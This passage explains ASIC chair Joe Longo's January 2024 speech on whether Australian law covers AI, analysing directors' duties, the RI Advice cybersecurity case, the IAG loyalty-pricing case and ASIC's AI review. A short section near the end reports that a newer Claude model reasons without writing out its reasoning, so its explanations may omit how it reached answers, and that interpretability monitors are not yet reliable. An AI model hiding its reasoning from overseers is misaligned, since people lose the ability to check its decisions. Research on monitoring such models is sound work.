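# Joe Longo's January 2024 speech on whether existing law is enough for AI

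## Australian AI policy and ASIC's role in January 2024

On 31 January 2024, Joe Longo gave a keynote address in Sydney on whether Australian law was ready for artificial intelligence. Longo chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the national regulator of companies, financial markets, financial services and consumer credit. In *We're not there yet*, Longo (2024) said that existing law already regulated AI, although Parliament had written it without AI in mind. He also said that this law might only punish harm caused by AI, not prevent it.

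Two weeks before Longo's speech, the Australian Government published its own view on whether existing law was enough for AI in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Longo, who called it the interim report, opened his speech with a sentence from it.

### What ASIC regulates and enforces

ASIC is an independent government body that has its own statute, the ASIC Act, but does most of its work under a larger law, the Corporations Act 2001, according to ASIC's *Our role*. ASIC's *Who we regulate* lists businesses that deal in superannuation (Australian retirement savings), managed funds, shares, derivatives and insurance, as well as consumer lenders, mortgage brokers, and share and futures exchanges. An AI system that scores borrowers or prices home insurance will usually belong to a firm on that list. A company that owns an AI system for reading X-rays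 will usually not be on it, but its directors still owe duties under the Corporations Act.

ASIC grants the licences that financial services and credit businesses need, and a business that holds one is called a licensee. ASIC's *Powers* also lists investigating suspected breaches, banning individuals and defective products, issuing infringement notices and prosecuting offenders. For larger sums, ASIC asks a court for a civil penalty, a fine that needs no criminal conviction. When Longo spoke, it was already seeking such penalties against two subsidiaries of the insurer IAG. ASIC (2023) alleged that they had misled customers about loyalty discounts through the way they ran a pricing algorithm.

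ASIC cannot pass laws and has only the powers that Parliament's statutes give it. It can write rules in a few fields, such as the conduct of trading on exchanges, but it may need permission. For rules on financial benchmarks (published reference rates), the *Corporations Act 2001* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2024) requires ASIC to consult the public and obtain the minister's consent, except in an emergency. Longo could therefore bring cases to test how far existing law reached, but he could not close any gaps they exposed.

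### Broad duties and rules written for AI

The law that ASIC enforces is mostly technology-neutral, which means that it governs conduct whatever tool is used, including AI. A firm that misleads its customers about a price breaks the law whether a clerk or a neural network calculated the price. Much of this law also consists of principle-based duties, which set a broad standard, such as acting with care, without listing the steps required. Some technology-neutral rules are specific, however. Licensees, for instance, have 30 days to report a significant breach to ASIC, whatever technology was involved.

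The alternative is a rule that applies specifically to AI and takes effect before anyone uses the system. The Australian Government called this ex-ante regulation and defined it as intervention to limit harms before they occur, particularly in the design of systems. The government's leading foreign example was the European Union's AI Act, on which the EU's institutions had reached agreement in December 2023. The act requires rigorous quality assurance for high-risk systems before and after deployment.

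A rule written too closely around current AI may not cover later systems, which is why some submitters to the government wanted neutral or "outcomes focused" law. A broad duty adapts better, but firms have to work out for themselves what it requires, and a court may not decide until years later whether they did enough. Other submitters warned that without ex-ante rules, a country can rely too heavily on laws that address harm only after it occurs.

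Directors' duties were Longo's first example of broad law that reaches AI. Directors owe these duties to their company under both the Corporations Act and judge-made law, as a judge explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Recent Developments in Australian Corporate Governance*. One is to act in good faith in the company's best interests. Another, more relevant to AI, requires directors and officers to use reasonable care and diligence in their work. Section 180 of the act is the statutory form of this duty, and Saunders (2019) credits the duty with an important part in setting private-sector governance standards.

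Courts have clarified what directors' duty of care and diligence requires. In a 2026 decision about the casino company Star Entertainment, the judge held that directors must put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management, and must bring "an enquiring mind" to the information they receive, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Above Board* (2026). The same standard could easily apply to a board that approves an AI system without asking how it works. But the duty is broad, which leaves some doubt about its limits. Hodge and Tame wrote a legal opinion, *Directors' section 180 duty of care and diligence & regulatory compliance obligations*, on how it applies to a company's compliance with regulation, a risk much older than AI.

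Longo's second example rested on section 912A of the Corporations Act, which sets out the general obligations of financial services licensees. Two of its paragraphs matter here. They are the two that the financial advice firm RI Advice admitted breaching in a cybersecurity case, as Clayton Utz's *Managing cybersecurity risk precedent ASIC enforcement action provides key learnings* records:

- Paragraph (1)(a) obliges a licensee to do everything necessary to ensure that it provides its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly".
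- Paragraph (1)(h) obliges it to have "adequate risk management systems".

Neither paragraph mentions technology. ASIC's *AFS licensing* (2022), the regulator's guide to these obligations, describes them as principles-based and flexible. It does not prescribe how a firm should comply, because the act leaves that decision to the licensee. It says a licensee should have a structured process for identifying risks, above all those that could hurt consumers or market integrity, and should put controls in place and check that they work. How elaborate these measures need to be depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the business. A licensee stays responsible for functions it outsources, so a lender that buys a scoring model from a software company cannot pass its duties to the seller.

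The meaning of "efficiently, honestly and fairly" has changed considerably in recent years. Mallesons' *How the general "efficiently, honestly and fairly" obligation has adapted* (2026) lists the courts' work on its scope among the more important changes in Australian financial services law. ASIC treats the obligation as standalone, so a firm can breach it, for example by breaking its contracts with clients, even if it satisfies every other duty in the section.

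Since 13 March 2019 a court has been able to impose a civil penalty for breach of either paragraph, as ASIC's *Court finds RI Advice failed to adequately manage cybersecurity risks* (2022) notes. The maximum for a company is the greatest of 50,000 penalty units (a unit is a dollar sum fixed by law), three times the benefit it gained and the detriment it avoided, or 10% of a year's turnover (capped at 2.5 million units). ASIC can also suspend or cancel the licence without going to court.

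However, paragraph (1)(h) does not apply to most bodies that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises, which include the banks and insurers. They answer to APRA for their risk management instead, though paragraph (1)(a) still binds them when they hold a licence. Paragraph (1)(h) looks like the most useful duty against a badly governed AI system, but ASIC cannot enforce it against many of the country's largest financial firms.

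The duty to manage risk is preventive in form, since a firm can breach it before any customer loses money. But section 912A does not require a licensee to show ASIC a new system before switching it on. A licence applicant has to satisfy ASIC that it will be able to comply. After that, ASIC depends on its own surveillance and on the breaches that firms report. An ex-ante rule for AI would add to the general duty by applying to the particular system.

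### Longo's remarks of June 2023

The government opened its consultation on AI on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. Longo spoke about the subject on 20 June, at a forum for firms in the derivatives and wholesale markets, and urged them to respond to the paper.

In *ASIC encourages financial industry organisations to help lead through change*, Longo (2023) reminded his audience that they had used algorithmic trading and AI for more than a decade. He still thought generative AI, which produces text and images, was a step change, and he saw no real consensus on how to regulate AI, "if at all". He then raised what he called a very practical issue. If a firm cannot explain how a system works, "how can you justify using it?" The technology news site iTnews featured that question prominently in *ASIC calls for generative AI clarity*.

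Longo put the burden on firms. He asked them to look at the tools available for explaining AI systems, and to make sure they understood every use of AI in their organisation and could give the reason for a particular decision or prediction. He worried that fear of being left behind would push them to adopt systems without proper controls. *ASIC warns of AI FOMO, flags regulation* (Ford, 2023) took its headline from the same concern. ASIC expected firms to build in controls at the design stage and have them in place "before new tech is switched on". This was close to an ex-ante rule in substance, but it was an expectation voiced in a speech, and ignoring it would not by itself have broken the law.

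Longo had already told the forum that a change of technology did not change a firm's existing obligations around good governance, a claim he repeated in January 2024. He described the questions about regulating AI as unanswered at the forum, but he did not suggest that the law ASIC enforced might fail to prevent harm. He raised that possibility in January 2024, after the government had done so.

### The government's interim response

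The consultation closed on 4 August 2023. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response safe and responsible AI consultation*, it drew more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and the government also heard from 345 people at online town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. Almost all submitters called on the government to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies would not be enough. But industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones, or a dedicated AI act like the EU's.

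The Australian Government published its response on 17 January 2024. Near the start, it gave the finding that Longo quoted, that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". In the same sentence, it said that the response to harms after they occur also needed more work, so it was not fully confident in the law's power to punish or compensate. It repeated the finding later in the document without the word "likely". The government based the finding on an initial analysis of the submissions, work across its own agencies and international discussions. These sources are good evidence of what informed people feared, but weaker evidence of how often the law had failed.

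The government also pointed out that people who develop and use AI were already subject to various Australian laws. These included privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property and anti-discrimination law, which apply across the economy, and rules for particular sectors such as medical devices, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services. Submissions had identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. It was unclear, for example, whether someone who uses AI to make a deepfake could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct. Both of Longo's claims had a basis in government policy, and he quoted the document for each.

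What the government proposed was more cautious than what it found. Its main commitment was to "consider and consult on" mandatory guardrails, binding duties for those who develop or use AI in high-risk settings, an idea it went on to drop in December 2025. The guardrails might have covered three things:

- testing, before and after a system's release, perhaps by independent experts
- transparency, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI and reporting publicly on a system's limits
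- accountability, such as giving named roles responsibility for safety

In the meantime, it promised a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry on labelling AI-generated material and a temporary expert advisory group. It would also carry on with existing reforms to privacy, online safety and misinformation laws. Low-risk uses of AI were to continue "largely unimpeded".

The government had not settled what counted as high risk. Its discussion paper had suggested impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples, which offered banks little guidance. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* noted at the time that the government also had not chosen between amending existing laws and some other approach. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, sounded more decided, saying in iTnews' *Gov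 considers mandatory guardrails for AI* that Australians wanted "stronger guardrails to manage higher-risk AI".

### The symposium and Stephen Jones's address

Longo spoke on 31 January to an audience of more than 90 people who worked on AI governance. They were attending the first day of the Shaping Our Future Symposium, which the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) held under the theme "Bridging the Governance Gap". The institute recorded three panels, on international trends in regulation, how organisations should govern their own AI, and involving the communities that AI affects. Speakers included the government's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, and a safety manager from the construction union.

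Longo remarked that the theme assumed a gap. *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, from his hosts at the UTS Human Technology Institute, had already praised the government for recognising that existing laws were inadequate to protect Australians from AI harms. Few people in the room would have needed persuading of Longo's second claim, but his first was less comfortable for an audience waiting for new rules.

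Stephen Jones, the Assistant Treasurer, gave the opening address and made the case for existing law before Longo did. "This is not a lawless environment," he told the symposium in Treasury's *Address to the UTS Shaping our Future Symposium, Sydney* (2024). His general principle was to "regulate activity, not technology", so that if someone uses a technology harmfully, the law focuses on the harm. He gave the example of AI-generated videos he had seen in which he appeared to promote financial products. On his principle, the law should target the fraud, which would be just as wrong if the fraudster had hired an actor. Jones also insisted that a business cannot outsource its legal obligations, which is ASIC's position on licensees and their suppliers.

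The UTS Human Technology Institute summarised Jones as highlighting "the need for mandatory guardrails", but he did not go that far in the transcript. He accepted that there would be "some need for some bespoke intervention", meaning regulation written specially for AI, but treated it as an addition to the general law. He said only that the government had "committed to consider" guardrails in high-risk settings. He left the approach to Husic, who was leading the work, and warned that even defining high risk would be "a matter of conjecture".

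## The claim that AI was already regulated

Longo used the first half of his speech to argue that AI was already regulated. He began with a prediction by Microsoft's AI technology and policy lead in Asia that in 2024 "we start to build" sensible AI regulation. Longo shared the sentiment but objected to its implication that AI was a "Wild West" without any law, which he said could not be "further from the truth."

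Longo took his list of laws from the government's interim response. Of the five economy-wide fields it named, from privacy to anti-discrimination, ASIC enforces only corporations law. For example, a borrower rejected by a lender's scoring model because of her race would take a federal discrimination complaint to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The list gave only examples, and it leaves out the ASIC Act's ban on misleading statements about financial services, which is the most important law in ASIC's own case about a pricing model.

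Longo then said that, under the law he was responsible for, directors had to pay special attention to their broad duties as their companies deployed AI. But he cited no case in which a court had held a director liable over AI, and ASIC had brought both of the cases he discussed next against companies. Longo did not say how much a director should ask about a model before approving it.

### RI Advice and cybersecurity

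RI Advice was a licensee that gave financial advice through independently owned practices, which kept clients' personal details on their own systems. These practices had served at least 60,000 retail clients since May 2018. Rofe (2022), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd*, listed nine cybersecurity incidents at the practices:

- **June 2014:** Someone hacked an adviser's email account and asked five clients for money. One of them transferred about $50,000.
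- **June 2015:** A hacker broke into a website provider and put a fake home page on a practice's site.
- **September 2016:** A client received a fraudulent request for money in an employee's name. Everyone at the practice used the same password.
- **January 2017:** Ransomware locked files on a reception computer.
- **May 2017:** A hacker forced a way into a server and held the details of some 220 clients for ransom. The practice never recovered the file.
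- **December 2017 to April 2018:** An intruder had access to a server for several months, which compromised the personal information of several thousand clients. Some reported that others had misused it.
- **May 2018:** Someone got into an adviser's email and asked the bookkeeper for a bank transfer.
- **August 2019:** Someone used an employee's email address to send phishing messages to more than 150 clients.
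- **April 2020:** Someone used the same address to send more of them.

Inquiries after the incidents found that some practices lacked current antivirus software, email filtering or working backups, and that some staff shared passwords. RI Advice had tried to manage the risk by running training sessions, setting up a process for reporting incidents and writing security terms into its contracts with advisers. It later admitted that these measures were inadequate and that it took too long to put better ones in place.

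The contravention period ran from 15 May 2018, the day RI Advice learned of the long server intrusion, to 5 August 2021. By 6 August, most practices had adopted most of the measures in the firm's cybersecurity guide. Rofe declared that the firm had breached section 912A(1)(a), on efficient and fair services, and section 912A(1)(h), on risk management systems. ASIC never alleged dishonesty. The breach did not depend on the hacks themselves, since at least six of the nine ended before the contravention period began.

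The court ordered RI Advice to hire a cybersecurity expert within a month to identify any further measures it needed. It had to start on those measures within 90 days of hiring the expert, pay for the work and give ASIC the expert's written reports. It also had to contribute $750,000 to ASIC's legal costs. ASIC originally asked for a penalty too, but the final orders did not include one.

Longo said it was "certainly not a stretch" to apply the thinking in this case to licensees' use of AI. The wording of the act probably supports him. These paragraphs of section 912A mention neither AI nor cybersecurity. Rofe reasoned that cyber risk was a significant part of the risk of providing financial services, that it changed over time, and that good controls could reduce it to an acceptable level, though never to zero. The same could be said of the risk when an advice firm uses a model to recommend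 investments.

The case is weak precedent, however. The parties settled just before a hearing due to start on 4 April 2022, and the only evidence was a statement of agreed facts. A judge must still be satisfied that agreed orders are appropriate and within the court's power, but under the principles Rofe applied, the court should be restrained in scrutinising a settlement when both sides have lawyers. RI Advice conceded that section 912A required it to manage cyber risk, so nobody argued otherwise. There was little earlier authority to support the result, because no court appeared to have considered paragraph (1)(h) in a relevant way. A single judge's decision on a conceded point would not stop a later defendant from contesting that point, whether the case was about cybersecurity or AI.

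The parties disagreed about how to set the standard, and the judge's answer would matter in an AI case. ASIC had referred to the performance "that the public is entitled to expect". RI Advice objected, and Rofe agreed that public expectations were the wrong measure in a technical field and said the court should look to "the reasonable person qualified in that area", probably with the help of expert evidence. Both sides had commissioned expert reports on the security measures such a firm needed, and the firm's own guide contained 11 best practices. In early 2024, experts had much less established practice to draw on for AI, so ASIC might easily persuade a court that the duty covered AI but still struggle to prove that a particular firm had fallen short.

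### How IAG's insurers priced loyalty

Longo's other example was ASIC's case against two IAG subsidiaries, Insurance Australia Limited (IAL) and Insurance Manufacturers of Australia (IMA), over discounts on home insurance. IAL offered customers of its SGIO and SGIC brands a loyalty discount based on how long they had been customers and how many policies they held. IMA gave RACV customers one discount for years of membership and another for holding several policies. According to ASIC, the two companies renewed more than a million policies under these brands between January 2017 and December 2022.

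ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) describes how the insurers calculated a renewal price:

1. A demand model, a statistical model of how customers respond to price, predicted how likely each customer was to renew at different premiums.
2. A process called renewal optimisation used these predictions to help set an initial premium. Its aims included covering the cost of claims and reaching a desired level of profit. Customers who were less likely to accept a higher price got smaller percentage increases, and those who were more likely to accept one got larger increases.
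3. The insurer deducted any discounts from the initial premium.
4. It added government charges.

The loyalty discount came off a price that might already have gone up because the customer was loyal. For SGIO and SGIC policies, the model's inputs at various times included how long customers had held their policies, how many they held and the size of their loyalty discount. ASIC alleges that the model generally rated longer-standing customers as more likely to renew.

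In this invented example, two customers renew from the same starting premium of $1,000, but only the longer-standing one qualifies for a 10% loyalty discount. The middle column shows what that customer would pay if both had the same initial increase.

| | Newer customer | Loyal customer, same increase | Loyal customer, larger increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting premium | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
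| Increase before discount | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Initial premium | $1,050 | $1,050 | $1,120 |
| Loyalty discount | None | $105 | $112 |
| Price before government charges | $1,050 | $945 | $1,008 |
| Saving compared with newer customer | None | $105 | $42 |

The loyal customer expects to save 10%, or $105, but saves only 4%, or $42, and would save nothing if the initial increase were about 16.7%. Yet the renewal notice for the customer who saves $42 could truthfully show a deduction of $112, more than the $105 it would have shown with the smaller increase. The dispute is therefore about how much the insurers led customers to believe the discount was worth.

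### ASIC's allegations and the insurers' defence

ASIC argues that the insurers' statements about discounts amounted to a promise that, when setting the price before the discount, they would not use a customer's likelihood of renewing in a way that might offset the discount. ASIC says this was false or, failing that, that the insurers had no reasonable grounds for saying it. Under the second argument, ASIC would not have to reconstruct what happened to every customer's premium, because Australian law treats a statement about the future as misleading if the person making it lacked reasonable grounds.

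ASIC has worded its claim carefully, saying that using the model "resulted", "tended to result" or "may have tended to result" in larger increases for longer-standing customers. For SGIO and SGIC, its later pleadings exclude the third version of the model, which went live in September 2021, from this claim.

ASIC's allegation most relevant to AI is that neither insurer knew whether, or how far, the loyalty-related factors in the model affected individual customers' premiums. ASIC alleges that both knew the model was meant to give larger increases to people who would probably accept them, but unreasonably failed to check that this left the promised discounts intact. This is part of ASIC's argument that they breached the duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. When ASIC announced the case, its deputy chair, Sarah Court, said that insurers needed robust controls for such promises, "especially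 where complex pricing systems and algorithms are used".

Three policyholders have brought a separate class action against the same two companies in the Supreme Court of Victoria, where the insurers have answered similar allegations. One of the three represents people who renewed SGIO or SGIC home policies between May 2018 and May 2024, according to Dawson, Williams and Inglis's *Consolidated Statement of Claim* (2025). The class action also covers IAL's NRMA brand, which is not part of ASIC's case. The companies' defence in the class action is a good guide to their position, although it is not their answer to ASIC.

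In Insurance Australia Limited's *Defence* (2025), the two companies admit that they used demand modelling for some policies, with roughly 50 to 80 factors at a time. They admit that these included measures of loyalty, though not after 5 September 2021. But they say the model's output was only one input into the price. Others included estimates of ordinary risk and of natural perils, the attributes of other policies in the optimisation, and business judgment. They also applied rules called constraints, which limited price changes partly based on how long the customer had been with the insurer.

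The companies deny making the alleged promises about discounts. They also deny that any such promises would have been about the future, and say they had reasonable grounds for them in any case. Insurance Australia Limited says IMA stopped using this pricing process for RACV policies in about November 2023, roughly three months after ASIC sued.

The constraints may be the insurers' best factual argument. If they were tight enough, they could have protected loyal customers from most of the effect in the invented example. The point about multiple inputs is weaker, because a factor can raise a price without determining it alone. It may even help ASIC. If a premium depended on dozens of factors, several models and the attributes of other people's policies, an insurer could hardly know how loyalty affected the price without testing for it.

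### Whether the IAG case is about AI

Longo said that "AI-related issues arise" in the case and that the demand model was part of a pricing process, but he did not call the model AI. ASIC's concise statement does not mention AI. It says the model used the factors that the insurers considered most statistically significant. That could describe machine learning or a conventional regression, which estimates how several factors relate to an outcome.

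ASIC announced the IAG case in August 2023 as part of its enforcement work on insurers' pricing promises, not as part of a campaign on AI. General insurers were then repaying more than $815 million to over 5.6 million customers for pricing failures reported since 2018. ASIC was also suing another insurer, RACQ, over its statements about discounts. Five months later, Longo used the IAG case as an example of AI regulation.

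The example is still a reasonable one. If the law is technology-neutral, ASIC should not need to prove that a model is AI, and its case against IAG would be much the same if the model were a neural network. The allegation that the insurers did not understand the effect of their own model would apply particularly well. But the case cannot show how a court would deal with a system whose workings even its developers cannot explain, because ASIC's complaint that the insurers failed to check the effect on discounts assumes that they could have checked it.

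IAL had already lost another case about discounts. In June 2023 the Federal Court ordered it to pay $40 million for misleading more than 600,000 NRMA customers between March 2014 and September 2019, as reported in The New Daily's *Insurance giant IAG fined $40m for dudding NRMA customers out of discounts* (2023). That penalty was for failing to give customers discounts it had promised. It does not settle ASIC's claim in the current case that the insurers undermined the discounts by how they set the price beforehand.

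### From investigation to trial

ASIC was investigating IAL's discounts by February 2021, when it first required the company to produce documents. It filed the civil penalty case on 24 August 2023, almost exactly six years after the first of the three demand models went live, and then amended its claim several times. In the latest version, the *Third Further Amended Originating Process* (2025), ASIC seeks declarations that the insurers broke the law, penalties, costs and orders making them publicise any penalty at their own expense. The alleged contraventions run from August 2017 to January 2023 for IAL and to August 2023 for IMA.

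Shortly before the trial, ASIC lost a dispute over a key document. In May 2022 it had demanded any reports on how far demand modelling affected premiums, and whether anyone had considered the effect on loyalty discounts. The insurers listed a June 2020 technical paper by an actuary at the consultancy Finity as covered by the demand, but withheld it as privileged. They later showed it to ASIC under a confidentiality agreement, and ASIC wanted to use it as evidence. Rofe (2026) held in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* on 18 February that the paper was privileged because the insurers had obtained it mainly for legal advice. ASIC therefore had to argue about what the insurers knew without a paper that seems to have dealt with that subject.

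The trial on liability began on 13 April 2026 and ended on 1 May, when Justice Anderson reserved judgment. ASIC's page on the case listed no judgment at the end of August, and news searches up to early December found none.

### ASIC's promise to test the law

Longo ended this half of the speech by promising that ASIC would "act, and act early" to deter bad behaviour. It was willing to test the law where it was unclear or where companies tried to exploit what they saw as gaps. It would examine how firms oversaw their AI systems and managed the risks, and had already begun reviewing licensees' use of AI.

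His two cases are poor examples of acting early. ASIC sued RI Advice in August 2020, more than six years after the first hack on the list, and the IAG case took about as long to reach court. They also show that a regulator cannot control what it learns from a test case. RI Advice settled, which left the reach of section 912A largely unargued. The IAG case went to trial, but much of it depends on what customers would have understood by a loyalty discount. If Justice Anderson finds that the insurers never made the promises ASIC alleges, he may have little need to decide how well an insurer must understand its own pricing model.

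## The claim that existing law may not prevent harm

In the second half of his speech, Longo turned to what existing law might fail to do, mostly by asking questions. The main one was whether current regulation could ensure enough transparency and oversight to prevent unfair practices, and he answered, "I'm not so sure."

### How the argument works

Longo made his central point while discussing biased lending. Even if current laws were sufficient to punish bad action, he said, "their ability to prevent the harm might not be". He did not set out the argument formally, but it has roughly four steps:

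1. ASIC enforces broad duties mainly by proving, after the event, that a firm breached them. Longo took this for granted.
2. Some AI systems are opaque, meaning that the people who use them or live with their decisions cannot see or explain the reasons for an output. This makes a breach hard to detect.
3. Opacity also makes a breach hard to attribute. A lender may be unable to tell whether its model rejected someone because of bias or because it drew on more data than a human would.
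4. The law may therefore punish harm without preventing it.

Opacity also makes punishment harder, because ASIC cannot take a firm to court over a breach that nobody has found. If AI is as opaque as Longo feared, even his first claim, that existing law already regulates AI, is weaker in practice than it sounds.

Penalties deter harm when firms expect to pay them, and opacity makes payment less likely. Suppose a lender gains $1 million from a discriminatory model and would owe $3 million if ASIC proved the discrimination. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of proof is better than one in three. Deterrence also works poorly on a lender that doesn't know its model is biased, which was the case Longo described, because a penalty can at most give that lender a reason to check.

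ASIC made the same argument in its May 2024 submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the uptake of AI technologies in Australia*. ASIC said the law should ensure enough transparency and oversight to prevent unfair practices, and be strong enough to punish those that occur. But it conceded that some of the harms it listed had appeared overseas and were "yet to become prevalent" in Australia. Longo was making a forecast and had no Australian case of AI-related harm that the law had failed to prevent.

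### The speed of adoption

Longo also worried that AI was spreading faster than regulators could respond. He said the World Wide Web took seven years to gain 100 million users, while Facebook took four years, TikTok nine months and ChatGPT two months. He contrasted this with the two years that the Fair Work Ombudsman, the national workplace regulator, took to determine that Uber drivers were not employees. He called that the natural pace of a deliberative regulator and did not blame the Ombudsman.

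The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about finance. Millions of people can try a chatbot in a week, but that is little indication of how soon a bank will use one for loan applications. The Uber example is stronger than Longo made it sound. The Ombudsman was applying the existing distinction between employees and contractors, so it did not have to wait for Parliament to write a law about ride-sharing apps, but it still needed two years to settle what the existing law required.

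### Longo's scenarios

Longo's examples each combine three problems: opacity, accountability (who is to blame and what appeal exists) and harm to consumers. The table separates them.

| Scenario | Opacity | Accountability | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased credit scoring | The lender cannot see how the model disadvantages some borrowers, who may not know it exists | Is the developer or the lender to blame, and can the borrower appeal? | Vulnerable people lose access to credit |
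| An algorithm cuts off a customer or refuses a mortgage | The customer may get no reason | Will a person review the decision? | The customer has no bank account or home loan |
| Unexplained insurance premium | Neither customer nor insurer may know that the price is higher, or why | Who will challenge a price that nobody has noticed? | The customer overpays |
| AI investment manager that moves the market | The provider has no means of detecting what the system has learned to do | Do the rules on outsourcing make the provider answerable? | Investors lose money when prices fall |

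In the credit example, who is to blame is clearer than Longo suggested, because a lender stays responsible for a scoring model it buys. Borrowers also have a form of appeal, because the law requires licensees to have an internal complaints process. But a borrower who does not know that a model scored her may not know what to complain about. ASIC added in its submission that some scoring systems use unconventional data, such as social media activity and mobile phone use, which she would be even less likely to suspect.

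Longo's example of a bank cutting off a customer came from fraud detection, where algorithms look for suspicious transactions in real time. The customer will notice the harm immediately and may be unable to pay bills. They most need a quick appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, and an explanation of the algorithm can come later.

In the insurance example, by contrast, nothing visible happens. It resembles ASIC's allegation that IAG's insurers did not know how loyalty affected individual premiums. Harm is also hardest to define in this example, since a customer may pay more because the model has correctly identified a higher risk. Even a perfectly transparent model would be open to part of ASIC's objection to very detailed pricing, which is that it undermines risk pooling (the sharing of costs among customers with different risks) and could price out the most vulnerable.

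Many investors place stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. In the investment manager example, a trading system that learns from its profits might learn, without anyone intending it, to gain by pushing a price down to that level and triggering more selling. Australia bans market manipulation and has specific rules for automated trading, but Longo asked whether the rules that applied would have prevented the harm. Many of the victims would have no relationship with the provider, so its complaints process would be little use to them.

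He also imagined a provider using AI deliberately to favour products from related companies. There, opacity would give a dishonest firm an excuse.

### What ASIC's review found

In October 2024, ASIC published Report 798, *Beware the gap*, with the results of the review Longo had mentioned. ASIC examined 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. The licensees reported 624 uses of AI that were in operation or development in December 2023 and that directly or indirectly affected consumers. ASIC defined AI broadly enough to include advanced data analytics, so a statistical model that predicts loan defaults could count.

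The review is a better measure of speed than ChatGPT's user numbers. About 57% of the uses were less than two years old or still in development, and 14 of the 23 licensees planned to use more AI within a year. Only one of those 14 appeared to have improved its governance first. The other 13 were improving it at the same time or planned to.

ASIC also compared each firm's governance with its use of AI. At two licensees, both relatively small, use had clearly outrun governance. At four, governance was ahead. The remaining 17 were broadly in balance, although nine of them achieved this by using little AI and having few arrangements to govern it. The written policies were patchy:

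- About half of the licensees had updated their risk management policies or procedures specifically for AI.
- Twelve had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or related risks, such as bias.
- Ten had requirements or principles on telling consumers about AI, and some of these only prompted staff to consider it.
- None appeared to have a specific process for contesting an AI system's output.

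These figures support Longo best on disclosure and appeals, and partly on bias. Very few licensees raised the risk of algorithmic bias without prompting or indicated that they actively tested for it, and one said it did not test at all. This is evidence that firms were not looking for bias, but not that their models were biased.

A pricing example comes closer to showing harm. One licensee found that its model underestimated the risk of a group of customers, so it adjusted the settings, which raised their prices. It kept the higher prices even though it acknowledged that some of these customers might qualify for lower ones. ASIC saw no evidence that the licensee had considered its duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

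The review gives less support to the idea that firms were handing decisions to systems nobody could explain. Most of the models in use relied on established techniques with explainable results. Deep learning and generative AI, which are harder to interpret, made up 18% of current uses but 32% of those in development. Generative AI accounted for all of that difference, making up 5% of current uses and 22% of those in development. People generally made the final decision or set limits on what a model could do, and the fraud models ASIC described referred suspicious transactions to a person.

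ASIC did not test what happened to consumers, so it could not say how many people were wrongly refused credit by a model or whether anyone had overpaid for insurance. It excluded investing and trading, so it did not examine the case of Longo's rogue investment manager. The sample was not representative, because ASIC chose firms it thought most likely to use AI. ASIC has since planned a review of banks that covers the effects on customers, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*.

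### Duties that apply before harm

Longo distinguishes punishing harm from preventing it, but the two overlap, because a licensee can breach its duty to manage risk before any customer is harmed. In principle, ASIC could sue a lender as soon as it started using an untested credit model.

One lender in the review used a model on another company's platform to predict whether applicants would default, and a poor score could contribute to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after the launch, an internal report described the model as a "black box" and cited missing documentation, poor governance and the lack of a monitoring process. The lender kept using it for several months before switching to a simpler model that it could explain.

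The duty presumably applied from the first day, unless this lender was a firm whose risk management APRA supervises, but it did not prevent the launch. ASIC described the case without naming the lender or accusing it of a breach.

The case also suggests that much opacity is avoidable. The lender had bought a system it did not understand and failed to document it. It solved the problem by switching models. Another licensee could not identify the technique behind some of its models because suppliers were reluctant to reveal their intellectual property. Third parties had developed the models in 30% of the uses ASIC reviewed. A firm with enough bargaining power could insist on better information or buy from someone else.

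Longo's best reply is that ASIC usually enforces the duty years later, as it did with RI Advice. Until then, prevention depends on firms complying voluntarily. But ASIC can also act without going to court. It carried out the review under existing law, and when it asked specifically about bias, more licensees could show that they had considered the risk. Such supervision can reach a firm before its customers lose money, though it is slow, and the 23 firms reviewed are a small share of those ASIC regulates. The law mostly lacks a routine outside check before a system goes live.

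### Whether experts understand AI models

Longo quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to show how deep the problem of opacity went. Amodei had said in 2023 that "we, humanity, do not know how to understand" what goes on inside these models. Longo then asked again, as he had in June 2023, how anyone could justify using a system they cannot explain.

Three years later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had long aimed to explain the full mechanisms of neural networks but now favoured work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The company already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar change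 a year earlier, as Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons (the basic units of a network), even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, a bank would still have to work out from individual neurons why it turned down a particular customer.

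Lindsey also found that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a firm asks such a model to explain an answer, the explanation may therefore leave out much of how the model reached it.

Amodei's remark has held up fairly well, but Longo applied it too broadly. Amodei was talking about the large models that companies like Anthropic build, and most of the models in ASIC's review were much simpler. A lender that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can say which factors lowered an applicant's score, so it can easily answer Longo's question about justification.

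### The remedies Longo doubted

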